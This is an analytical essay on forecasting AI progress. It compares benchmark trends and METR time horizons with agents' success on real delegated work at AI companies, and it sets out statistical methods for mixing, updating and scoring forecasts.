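Factor analysis misses a weakness that all models share because it puts every benchmark on a scale with the same average and spread. It shows whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but not whether all fields advance at the same pace.

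Another reason Zhu's study could not have detected a lag in vision is that only one candidate benchmark used images, and Zhu left it out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the benchmarks involved robots.

Ho and colleagues' single index keeps information about benchmark difficulty and slope. It predicted scores fairly well from one capability number per model, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

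Such specialisation affects forecasts of the best score less than one might expect. The record on each benchmark goes to whichever developer has trained hardest for it, so a weakness holds the record back only if every developer shares it.

A shared rise over the years is also compatible with large differences at any one date. Suppose a model's skill in a field is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to that field. The correlation between two fields is then:

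correlation = general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

General ability varies a great deal across several years of models. If its variance is 4 and the variance of each benchmark's specific part is 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.8, about what Zhu found. General ability varies much less among the leading models of a single quarter. If its variance falls to 0.25 and the specific parts stay the same, the correlation is only 0.2. These variances are invented, but they show why models seem to differ mainly in one general ability over five years of results, yet look like specialists when only this month's models are compared.

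### Time horizons outside software

METR has compared the pace of progress across fields by measuring time horizons. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If two fields have the same doubling time, the one with shorter horizons is behind by a fixed number of months:

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons)

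The delay can be long even when the trends are parallel:

| Ratio of horizons | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months |

Small differences in pace matter more over time. If horizons double every four months in one field and every eight in another, a tenfold lead for the faster field grows to 28-fold after a year and 80-fold after two. METR found similar trends across the fields it examined, which is evidence against such large differences there but does not rule them out elsewhere.

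METR's original tasks offer some further evidence for parallel trends. Its researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long, but they improved at a similar rate on both. But the range of messiness was narrow because a computer could score all the tasks. Rein says a METR colleague would not call any of them messy.

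Horizons depend on how quickly people do the tasks as much as on the models, which explains part of the difference between fields. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds on the computer chores in OSWorld, so a model that fails half of them has a horizon of only a minute or two. Horizons are much longer for finding a fact in a large set of texts, because models can do it quickly while most people would need days to read them.

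Expertise complicates the comparison further, because METR times people who already have the relevant skills. Two tasks can therefore have the same length even if one requires years of study. Filan gives the example of a simple differential equation, which people who know how may solve in no more time than most people need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. Rein defends timing skilled people by arguing that other benchmarks already measure expertise. Models could answer mathematics Olympiad questions that very few people can, but they still often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, and METR wanted a measure that would capture such failures.

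Doubling times from different fields are also hard to compare. In METR's software tasks, difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Other fields may have similar flat stretches at other lengths, and progress in a field would seem unusually fast while its models were crossing one. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how difficulty changes with task length for each new benchmark of this kind.

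### Tasks that need judgement

AI progress currently lags most clearly on tasks where good work is hard to recognise or its value takes a long time to become clear. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for METR that included some of these tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

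Models are nevertheless improving at these tasks. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff, but the change is substantial and suggests that progress in judgement has not stopped.

It is harder to say whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding. The distances between verbal grades are unknown, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or compare a change in grade with a rise in log-odds. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Without a measured trend, a forecaster could easily conclude that judgement isn't improving when it is.

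### Why a benchmark lags

A low score can have several causes, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Cause of the lag | Example | Likely course |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025 | Follows the general trend with a delay |
| Little checkable feedback | Designing useful AI evaluations | Rises more slowly unless developers find another way to train for it |
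| Little attention from developers | WeirdML's format of five attempts and no tools | Can rise suddenly if developers start training for it |
| Weak perception or physical skill | Altered images, robotics | May need a trend line of its own |

FrontierMath is a good example of how difficulty affects scores, because mathematics has checkable answers and gets plenty of attention from developers. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, partly because problems in the benchmark were corrected. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. That score also reflects difficulty, and is no reason to think that the model's mathematical ability is falling behind its other abilities.

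When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, it's impossible to tell whether their results follow the general index. A benchmark that is merely difficult looks the same as one that requires a skill the models lack. The reason for the low scores usually becomes clearer once some models begin to succeed.

Feedback and attention are hard to separate because developers concentrate on skills they can train. Epoch AI notes that mathematics and programming have both. WeirdML helps a little to distinguish them. A computer can score the machine-learning code that models write for the benchmark, yet progress on it did not speed up. This suggests that attention matters too, though the benchmark's record is short.

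When a benchmark lags because developers have neglected its field, the lag is probably the easiest kind to remove. In the AXRP interview, Rein accepts the objection that METR's software tasks overestimate what models can do elsewhere, because developers have worked more on software than on other fields. But if the developers' methods are general, extending them to other work may depend mostly on commercial demand. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of neglect would then predict too little progress. Rein says it is an open question how far the methods generalise.

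The longest record of overly optimistic forecasts is in perception and physical skill. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in robotics, and Hypermind forecasters in 2021 overestimated how robust models would be to altered images. Both cases are several years old, so they show that such a lag can last but provide little evidence of its size today.

### How OSWorld caught up

AI systems lagged only temporarily on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks. When *Where's my ten minute AGI?* appeared, the best systems scored a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people, even though models could already do many software tasks lasting about an hour. By the end of 2025, the best score was 72.6%, about the same as the human score.

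This catch-up is weaker evidence about perception than it appears, because models can do much of OSWorld without a graphical interface and the organisers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. A forecaster who blamed the lag on poor vision and projected a separate, slower trend for OSWorld could have been right about vision but still badly wrong about the benchmark.

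## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what models with that score can do at work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how their own researchers use agents, which made it possible to check this directly. Those agents fail at much shorter tasks than expected from their benchmark results.

### Hours on the benchmark, minutes in the office

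In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have mistaken performance on tidy test problems for ability at real research. When he compares estimates of the 80% time horizon for matched models, the estimate from the capability index is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam gets the benchmark estimate by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. The company estimate is the 80% time horizon on the tasks that staff give to agents.

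A second comparison uses the best model available on 1 September, for which the index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the company horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the matched comparison uses the same company figures, the index implies a horizon of between six and seven hours for each company's own model.

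The AI 2027 scenario does worse, with ratios of 111 and 114, although its authors estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its overall pace. Both can be true because its horizons forecast METR's measure and are of little use for predicting performance on delegated office work.

Naam finds that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, forecasters can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed delay. They could if the gap stayed at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings. Real work would then trail the benchmark by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by 35 months if they double every seven.

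### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published its latest figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These four numbers allow a rough check on Naam's argument. Place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), draw a straight line through the two success rates in log-odds, and read off where it crosses 50% and 80%:

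| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates for software tasks. On these figures, agents quickly got better at long tasks but became barely more reliable on short ones. Naam's claim that real progress is slow would then hold for reliability but not for the length of task that agents can sometimes complete.

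The 80% row is the weaker of the two because it extends the line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Success rates on short tasks would be a much better basis for it.

Performance also differs greatly between kinds of work, which a single horizon does not show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

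### What staff choose to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's staff choose what to give an agent. Their choices change as they learn what agents are good at, so the success rate on those tasks can rise or fall even if the models stay the same.

Suppose that staff delegated only the two kinds of task in Udinmwen's report. If they began with inference coding alone, the success rate would be 25%. If they then made training-run checks 40% of the tasks they delegate, the rate would rise to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. That rise is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

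The success rate can also understate improvement, because staff may trust better agents with harder problems. Both biases seem to be present at OpenAI. In September it reported a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which they do well, but it also found that staff were delegating more high-level and long-running tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for the shift to harder tasks, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

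The comparison with benchmarks also depends on which tasks people delegate. People who have to wait for an agent, or clean up after it, will probably give it only tasks they expect it to finish. But by October the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers regularly had at least four running at once. When people use agents this much, it takes little extra effort to give one a task it will probably fail, so a low success rate may only mean that people are trying more tasks.

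For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Good work is probably often hard to recognise in those tasks, so the true success rate could be lower.

### The replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the delegated tasks might be impossible.

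The index is an uncertain guide to a model's time horizon on METR's tasks because it combines fields in which the model may not be equally strong. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. METR's tasks are mostly software, so estimates based on Astra's overall score will tend to overstate its horizon. The error should be small, though, because the two-point difference between Astra's overall and software scores is only a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

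The conversion has a more serious problem at the top of the scale. A model with an 80% horizon of more than six hours would typically have a 50% horizon well beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Naam's benchmark figures are thus extrapolations. The 3.1 hours that METR measured in May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is a large gap, but much smaller than 133. (The comparison is loose, because Mythos is an older model from a different company.)

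Anthropic's position matters for the figures of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google achieve internally. It can't explain the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models only with one another.

There is some evidence that Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Because the figure is a share of work, not a success rate, nobody can convert it into a horizon. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data for that reason, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

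Even a large lead at Anthropic would be evidence only about AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's finding of faster progress at the company is not evidence about fields where scarce data or vaguely defined work may hold models back.

The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so we know those tasks can be solved. Nobody checks delegated tasks this way, so a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%, and the measured 80% horizon would shrink towards zero however good the models became.

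The line through OpenAI's October figures can be redrawn with impossible tasks removed:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest | Ratio to the index's 6.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 15 |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 9 |

Impossible tasks could therefore account for more than half of the gap, but a ninefold difference would remain even if one task in five were impossible. They could also explain why the 80% horizon has grown so slowly, since they matter more as agents come to succeed at most of the possible tasks.

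Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how fast the people used as the baseline work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast on METR's code as the people METR had timed. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. If that person is a colleague who knows the code, an hour-long task at OpenAI involves far more work than an hour-long task on METR's scale. Dividing by 5 to 18 to correct for this would reduce the factor of 33 to roughly 2 to 7.

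The correction is probably too large for most of METR's tasks, which need little background knowledge. But the shorter horizon is the relevant one for an employer, whatever the reason for the difference, because the alternative to an agent is usually someone who knows the job.

Witkin, who concludes that the METR graph cannot be saved, gives other reasons to expect a gap. METR's tasks seldom penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with or against anyone else. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection from which METR drew many of its own have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. These criticisms concern the 2025 version and the models tested on it, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its current size.

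### One employer's work

Another way to test the link is to give models a real organisation's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and staff grade the results against the standard they expect of a colleague.

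An earlier attempt in February had covered the job of one researcher, Anson Ho. The models failed every task, and Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Their index scores were also close, so at that point the index was a good guide to their relative performance.

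The next pair of models did not fit this pattern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch AI's work and Astra 65%. Even a perfect forecast of both index scores would not have predicted this 17-point difference.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying important findings. A grade of 82% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of the job. If the missing part is the main finding, someone may have to redo the analysis.

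Epoch AI is one small employer, and the same models rank differently on other sets of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. So the 17 points are good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ in usefulness, but only weak evidence that Fable is more useful in general.

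Choosing representative tasks is difficult even for benchmarks built around paid jobs. Epoch AI notes that APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, used language models to make its tasks harder, and that it is unclear how much this made them differ from ordinary work.

The Remote Labor Index avoids part of this problem by using 240 freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The Decoder gives a slightly later figure of 16.1%.

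The level is low, which supports Naam, but it has risen quickly. It went from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, a rise of about 2 in log-odds, which is as large as going from 50% to 88%. Some of the rise came from better software around the models. Still, as in OpenAI's figures, performance on real work is far behind performance on benchmarks but not clearly stagnant.

### Customers paid sooner than expected

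Forecasts of AI revenue were much too low, whereas one would expect them to have been too high if benchmark scores greatly exaggerated how useful models are. Even the AI Digest respondents, who expected rapid progress and predicted benchmark scores fairly well, forecast only $16 billion for the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

A few respondents may have misunderstood the question, which asked for annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year) rather than total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI doubts this explains much. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine were clearly thinking of the annualised figure and only two of the full-year total.

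Some forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too optimistic.

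The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except on revenue.

Public concern fits the remark better, since only 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, against a forecast of 2%. Some forecasters who predicted more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to raise the number. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number. It is also hard for any new issue to score high on this question, because the result leaves out people who are alarmed by AI but more alarmed by prices.

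Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They were about right, since official figures show little effect. Building data centres adds to GDP, but that spending is a cost of producing AI, not a gain from using it.

### Why revenue and productivity came apart

An AI company earns revenue as soon as somebody finds its product worth the price, and the product need not be reliable for that. Suppose a worker spends a fifth of a task's usual time instructing an agent and checking the result, and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate p and a checking cost c, both as fractions, the saving is:

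time saved = p − c

At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the worker still saves 26% of the time on average, which can easily be worth paying for. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents are enthusiasts, but they also see the agents fail every day.

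The same saving looks small across a whole economy. By the LEAP panel's measure, people used AI on 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If each use saved 26% of the time and the tasks were of average length, total working time would fall by about 1.5%. Even that would raise productivity only if people used the freed time to produce more. Revenue of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so it can triple without noticeably changing national statistics.

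Greater reliability raises the saving because a higher success rate increases p, and once people trust the agent they can check its work less, which reduces c. In OpenAI's figures, the ability to finish short tasks dependably has improved least.

Larger gains depend on reorganising work. If a third of a project's time goes on decisions and reviews that people keep for themselves, even finishing everything else instantly makes the project only three times as fast. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects this kind of bottleneck to persist because people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the hard-to-formalise work in between. He cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point and ship software moderately faster, but the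 benefit to users is unclear.

Narayanan offers this as a default expectation, not a law. Companies have had little time to reorganise around agents that became useful in 2026, and current productivity figures would look much the same whether large gains were two years away or never coming. The revenue figures do rule out the strongest reading of Naam's gap, that benchmark progress has come with no gain in anything people value. They are compatible with a 33-fold difference in horizons, because customers pay for AI that helps them work, whereas Naam measures the work it can do alone.

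### Measuring the gap

Better data could narrow the range of possible gaps, which runs from 2 to 133. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that removes the problem of delegation by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

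Participants were assigned models at random, so they could not give the easier work to the better model. The pilot covers only one task, though, and progress on it is easy to measure. It also compares two models without including unaided work, so it measures the gain from a newer model and not the total contribution of AI.

A company could measure the gap directly by drawing a random sample of its staff's tasks before anyone decides whether to delegate them. It could time people who know the work, have them confirm that each task is possible, and run several generations of models on the same sample. If METR also measured those models on its own tasks, the two sets of results could be compared without using the capability index to link them. Success rates on tasks that take a few minutes would be particularly useful, because Naam's 80% horizons fall in that range and the published figures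 for long tasks give the least guidance there.

Anthropic could test the claim that it is far ahead by publishing success rates for tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has. An equivalent test for productivity would be to give agents to randomly chosen teams and measure how much work the teams finish over several months, and how much time they spend checking and fixing it.

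## How to forecast when indicators move at different speeds

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 12% in January, and a forecaster has to predict the best score at the end of December. Some similar benchmarks have been rising slowly and others quickly, and nobody knows which this one will follow. A useful forecast gives a probability to each range of scores, and the forecaster can build one from the starting score, the slow and fast trends, and the record of past errors.

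### Defining the quantity

Costa treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a compute budget, a judge that marks the answers, and a date. The forecasting question has to fix all of these. For the invented benchmark, it could ask for the best score on version 1 by 31 December, with one attempt and at most $10 of inference compute per problem. It should also specify who runs the test.

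The question also needs a rule for revisions, since a test may turn out to be as faulty as FrontierMath was. If the organisers still run the original problems, scores on those should count. If they don't, the forecaster can convert the new score to the old scale using models that have results on both versions. Costa recommends choosing those models in advance so that they cover the whole range of earlier scores. If too few models have both results, it is better to cancel the question than to argue about it afterwards.

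### Extrapolating in log-odds

A score of 12% is −1.99 in log-odds if the benchmark runs from 0% to 100%. If it were a multiple-choice test with ten options, guessing alone would earn 10%, and a model scoring 12% would have solved only about 2% of the problems that guessing would miss. Forecasters should subtract the score expected from guessing before extrapolating and add it back afterwards.

The next step is to find realistic rates. From the starting and final scores for 2025, most of them in Epoch AI's review, the best score rose by about 0.8 in log-odds on FrontierMath (counting from o3's first result), 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.7 on Cybench and 2.1 on OSWorld. A slow trend of 1.0 a year is therefore ordinary, and a fast trend of 2.5 is only a little above the top of that range. Starting from 12%, they lead to very different places:

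| Yearly gain in log-odds | Score after a year | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (slow trend) | 27% | 24 months |
| 1.75 (average of the two) | 44% | 14 months |
| 2.5 (fast trend) | 62% | 10 months |

On the ten-option test, the same two trends would give only about 15% and 30%, because a model scoring 12% would still be on the flat part of the curve.

The width of the forecast should be based on past errors on forecasts made equally far ahead, not on how confident the forecaster feels. Six earlier forecasts were made about a year ahead and have outcomes exact enough to use. In log-odds, Hypermind's 2021 forecasters missed by +1.94 on MATH and +0.47 on MMLU. The AI Digest respondents missed by +1.03 on Cybench, +0.57 on OSWorld, +0.03 on FrontierMath and −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified. The root-mean-square error is 0.97. Applying that spread to a forecast of 44% gives an 80% interval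 of 18% to 73%.

A two-year forecast needs a wider range than a one-year forecast. If errors come from many small independent surprises, the spread grows with the square root of time, so the two-year range should be about 40% wider. If they come from a wrong growth rate, the error doubles when the time doubles, so the range should be twice as wide. Past forecasts show both kinds of error, so the right width is somewhere between the two.

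### Two rival trends

Averaging the two gains gives 44%, which matches neither trend. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between two trends, and progress then followed the faster one.

If both trends are equally likely, 44% is still a defensible median, because the result is equally likely to fall above or below it. But it would be a mistake to treat 44% as the most probable score and draw a narrow range around it. A mixture avoids this by giving half the probability to each trend and spreading each half around that trend's prediction.

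The spread for each half should be smaller than 0.97, because the past errors already include cases where forecasters followed the wrong trend. Each trend's prediction is 0.75 from the midpoint, and variances (squared spreads) add up:

0.97² ≈ 0.6² + 0.75²

This leaves a spread of about 0.6 around each trend. The table compares the resulting mixture with a forecast that puts the same spread of 0.6 around the halfway point:

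| Best score at the end of December | Mixture of two trends | Narrow forecast around 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 20–30% | 18% | 13% |
| 30–40% | 15% | 24% |
| 40–50% | 12% | 26% |
| 50–60% | 14% | 20% |
| 60–70% | 15% | 11% |
| Above 70% | 14% | 3% |

The mixture has two peaks, with a dip where the narrow forecast is highest. A score below 27% has a one-in-ten chance under the narrow forecast, but a one-in-two chance if the slow trend continues.

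Forecasters can start with equal weights, but a trend that has lasted for years on many benchmarks deserves more weight than one based on a few recent models, unless the causes of the longer trend have changed. Forecasters should also allow for progress that follows neither trend. Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. In the example, the two trends together give about a 0.1% chance of a score above 90%. Moving a tenth of the probability to a very wide distribution, as Lifland suggests, raises that chance to 1.2% if the distribution has a spread of 2. This makes the forecast only slightly worse if one of the trends continues, and somewhat better if there is another surprise like the first MATH result.

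### Shifting the weights when a result arrives

Suppose that at the end of June a new model scores 30%. The slow trend predicted 18% by then and the fast trend 32%. Bayes' rule says how far the weights should move:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under the fast trend / probability of the result under the slow trend)

Over half a year, the spread around each trend is about 0.42 (0.6 divided by the square root of 2). In log-odds, the result is 0.65 above the slow trend's prediction, or about one and a half spreads, and 0.10 below the fast trend's. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is about 3.1 times as probable under the fast trend as under the slow one. The odds in favor of the fast trend therefore go from even to about 3.1 to 1, which raises its weight from 50% to about 76%.

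The forecast for December also now starts from 30%. Another six months leads to 41% on the slow trend and 60% on the fast trend. The median of the updated mixture is about 56%, up from 44%. The slow trend still has a quarter of the weight, which matters because one good result may be a lucky run or a one-off gain.

Todd's own forecasts seem to have shifted similarly. His range for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 5 to 9 hours, entirely above the 3.4 hours that the older doubling time implied.

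A result can also fit neither trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which made Cotra's January forecast look too low, came out two and a half months after the previous leader and had more than double that model's horizon. Taken at face value, this means the horizon was doubling about every two months, faster than either trend she was weighing. A forecaster who considered only those two trends would use Bayes' rule to move nearly all the weight to the faster one. If the forecaster had also left some probability that neither trend was right, much of the weight should move to that possibility instead, though METR's estimate was noisy enough to call for caution.

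### Borrowing from other benchmarks

A new benchmark has too few scores to establish a trend. If its score rises from 2% to 4% in the first two months, that is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, or 4.3 a year at the same rate. But on a test of 100 problems, that rise is only two more correct answers.

The forecaster could ignore this and use the average trend of all benchmarks, but then a benchmark with a long record of slow growth would get the wrong trend too. Partial pooling is a compromise that depends on how much each benchmark's own data can tell:

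estimate = w × own trend + (1 − w) × common trend

w = T² / (T² + E²)

Here T is how much trends really differ between benchmarks, and E is the uncertainty in the benchmark's own trend. When E is small, w is close to 1 and the benchmark keeps its own trend. When E is large, it borrows most of its trend from the others. The four gains from 2025 suggest a common trend of about 1.4 a year and a T of about 0.6, which gives these estimates:

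| | Own trend | Uncertainty (E) | Weight (w) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established benchmark | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| New benchmark | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Scores on the new benchmark would rise from 4% to 75% in a year if they followed its own trend, but only to about 18% under the pooled estimate.

Researchers in other fields have found that pooling related data helps most where data are scarce. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (2014) found that a model that pools related series predicted better than methods that treat each series alone, including on a series with only four observations. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) compared measurements across software projects and found that partial pooling improved most on separate estimates where there were few data points. Where there were many,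 separate estimates did nearly as well.

Unlike these examples, benchmarks need an adjustment for slope. Even if a single capability drives all scores, the same progress adds more log-odds on benchmarks with steeper curves. By Epoch AI's slope estimates, a ten-point gain on its capability index adds 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who knows the slopes should pool estimates of capability growth across benchmarks, then multiply the result by each benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues extend their index in a straight line and get 1.8 more units over three years, twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They warn that this extrapolation doesn't account for what drives progress.

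Choosing which benchmarks to pool takes judgement. A forecast for a robotics test should draw on other tests of perception and physical skill, if any exist, because a trend based mostly on coding and mathematics would make the forecast too high.

### Five misses can be one surprise

Pooling works because benchmarks move together, which also makes their forecast errors correlated. If forecasters don't anticipate a new training method that raises scores on five reasoning benchmarks, all five forecasts will be too low because of that one surprise.

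A simple formula gives the number of independent errors that n equally correlated errors are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five errors with a correlation r of 0.5 are equivalent to only 5/3 independent errors. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, all five results will come in above the median one time in 32 when the errors are independent, but one time in six when the correlation is 0.5. Five underestimates in a year are therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is biased, unless the benchmarks have little in common.

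The same caution applies to Bayes' rule. If one model sets records on five benchmarks on the same day, multiplying five likelihood ratios of 3.1 would give odds of nearly 300 to 1 for the fast trend. But all five results share the same developer, training and compute budget, so they should count as only one or two pieces of evidence.

### Scoring the forecast

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities were accurate. Calibration measures this across many forecasts, by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and 70 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated.

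A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one event from another, for example by saying 70% every time when 70% of such events happen. The Brier score also depends on how well the forecaster tells events apart. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to a benchmark score above 50% gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

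The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, where lower is better.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how false certainty can make forecasts less accurate. It compares AI forecasts of whether large cancer trials would be completed. Using the overall completion rate as the forecast for every trial gave a Brier score of 0.193. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and did worse, at 0.223. A standard correction that pulls extreme answers towards the middle improved the model's score to 0.148, which shows that it had useful information about the trials but stated it with far too much confidence.

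Forecasts of benchmark scores are full distributions, which forecasters often grade with the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is again better. If the invented benchmark ends the year at 75%, the mixture scores 2.2 because it gave about 11% to scores between 70% and 80%, while the narrow forecast scores 3.5 because it gave that range 3%. If the benchmark ends at 45%, the narrow forecast does better, scoring 1.3 against the mixture's 2.1.

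The log score can also show how much the two peaks improve the forecast. If one of the two trends continues, the narrow forecast scores on average 0.78 worse than a forecast made knowing which one, while the mixture scores 0.44 worse. A single wide hump around 44%, with the full spread of 0.97, scores 0.47 worse, so most of the mixture's advantage over the narrow forecast comes from its width. The two peaks are still useful because they show the forecaster which mid-year results would distinguish the trends.

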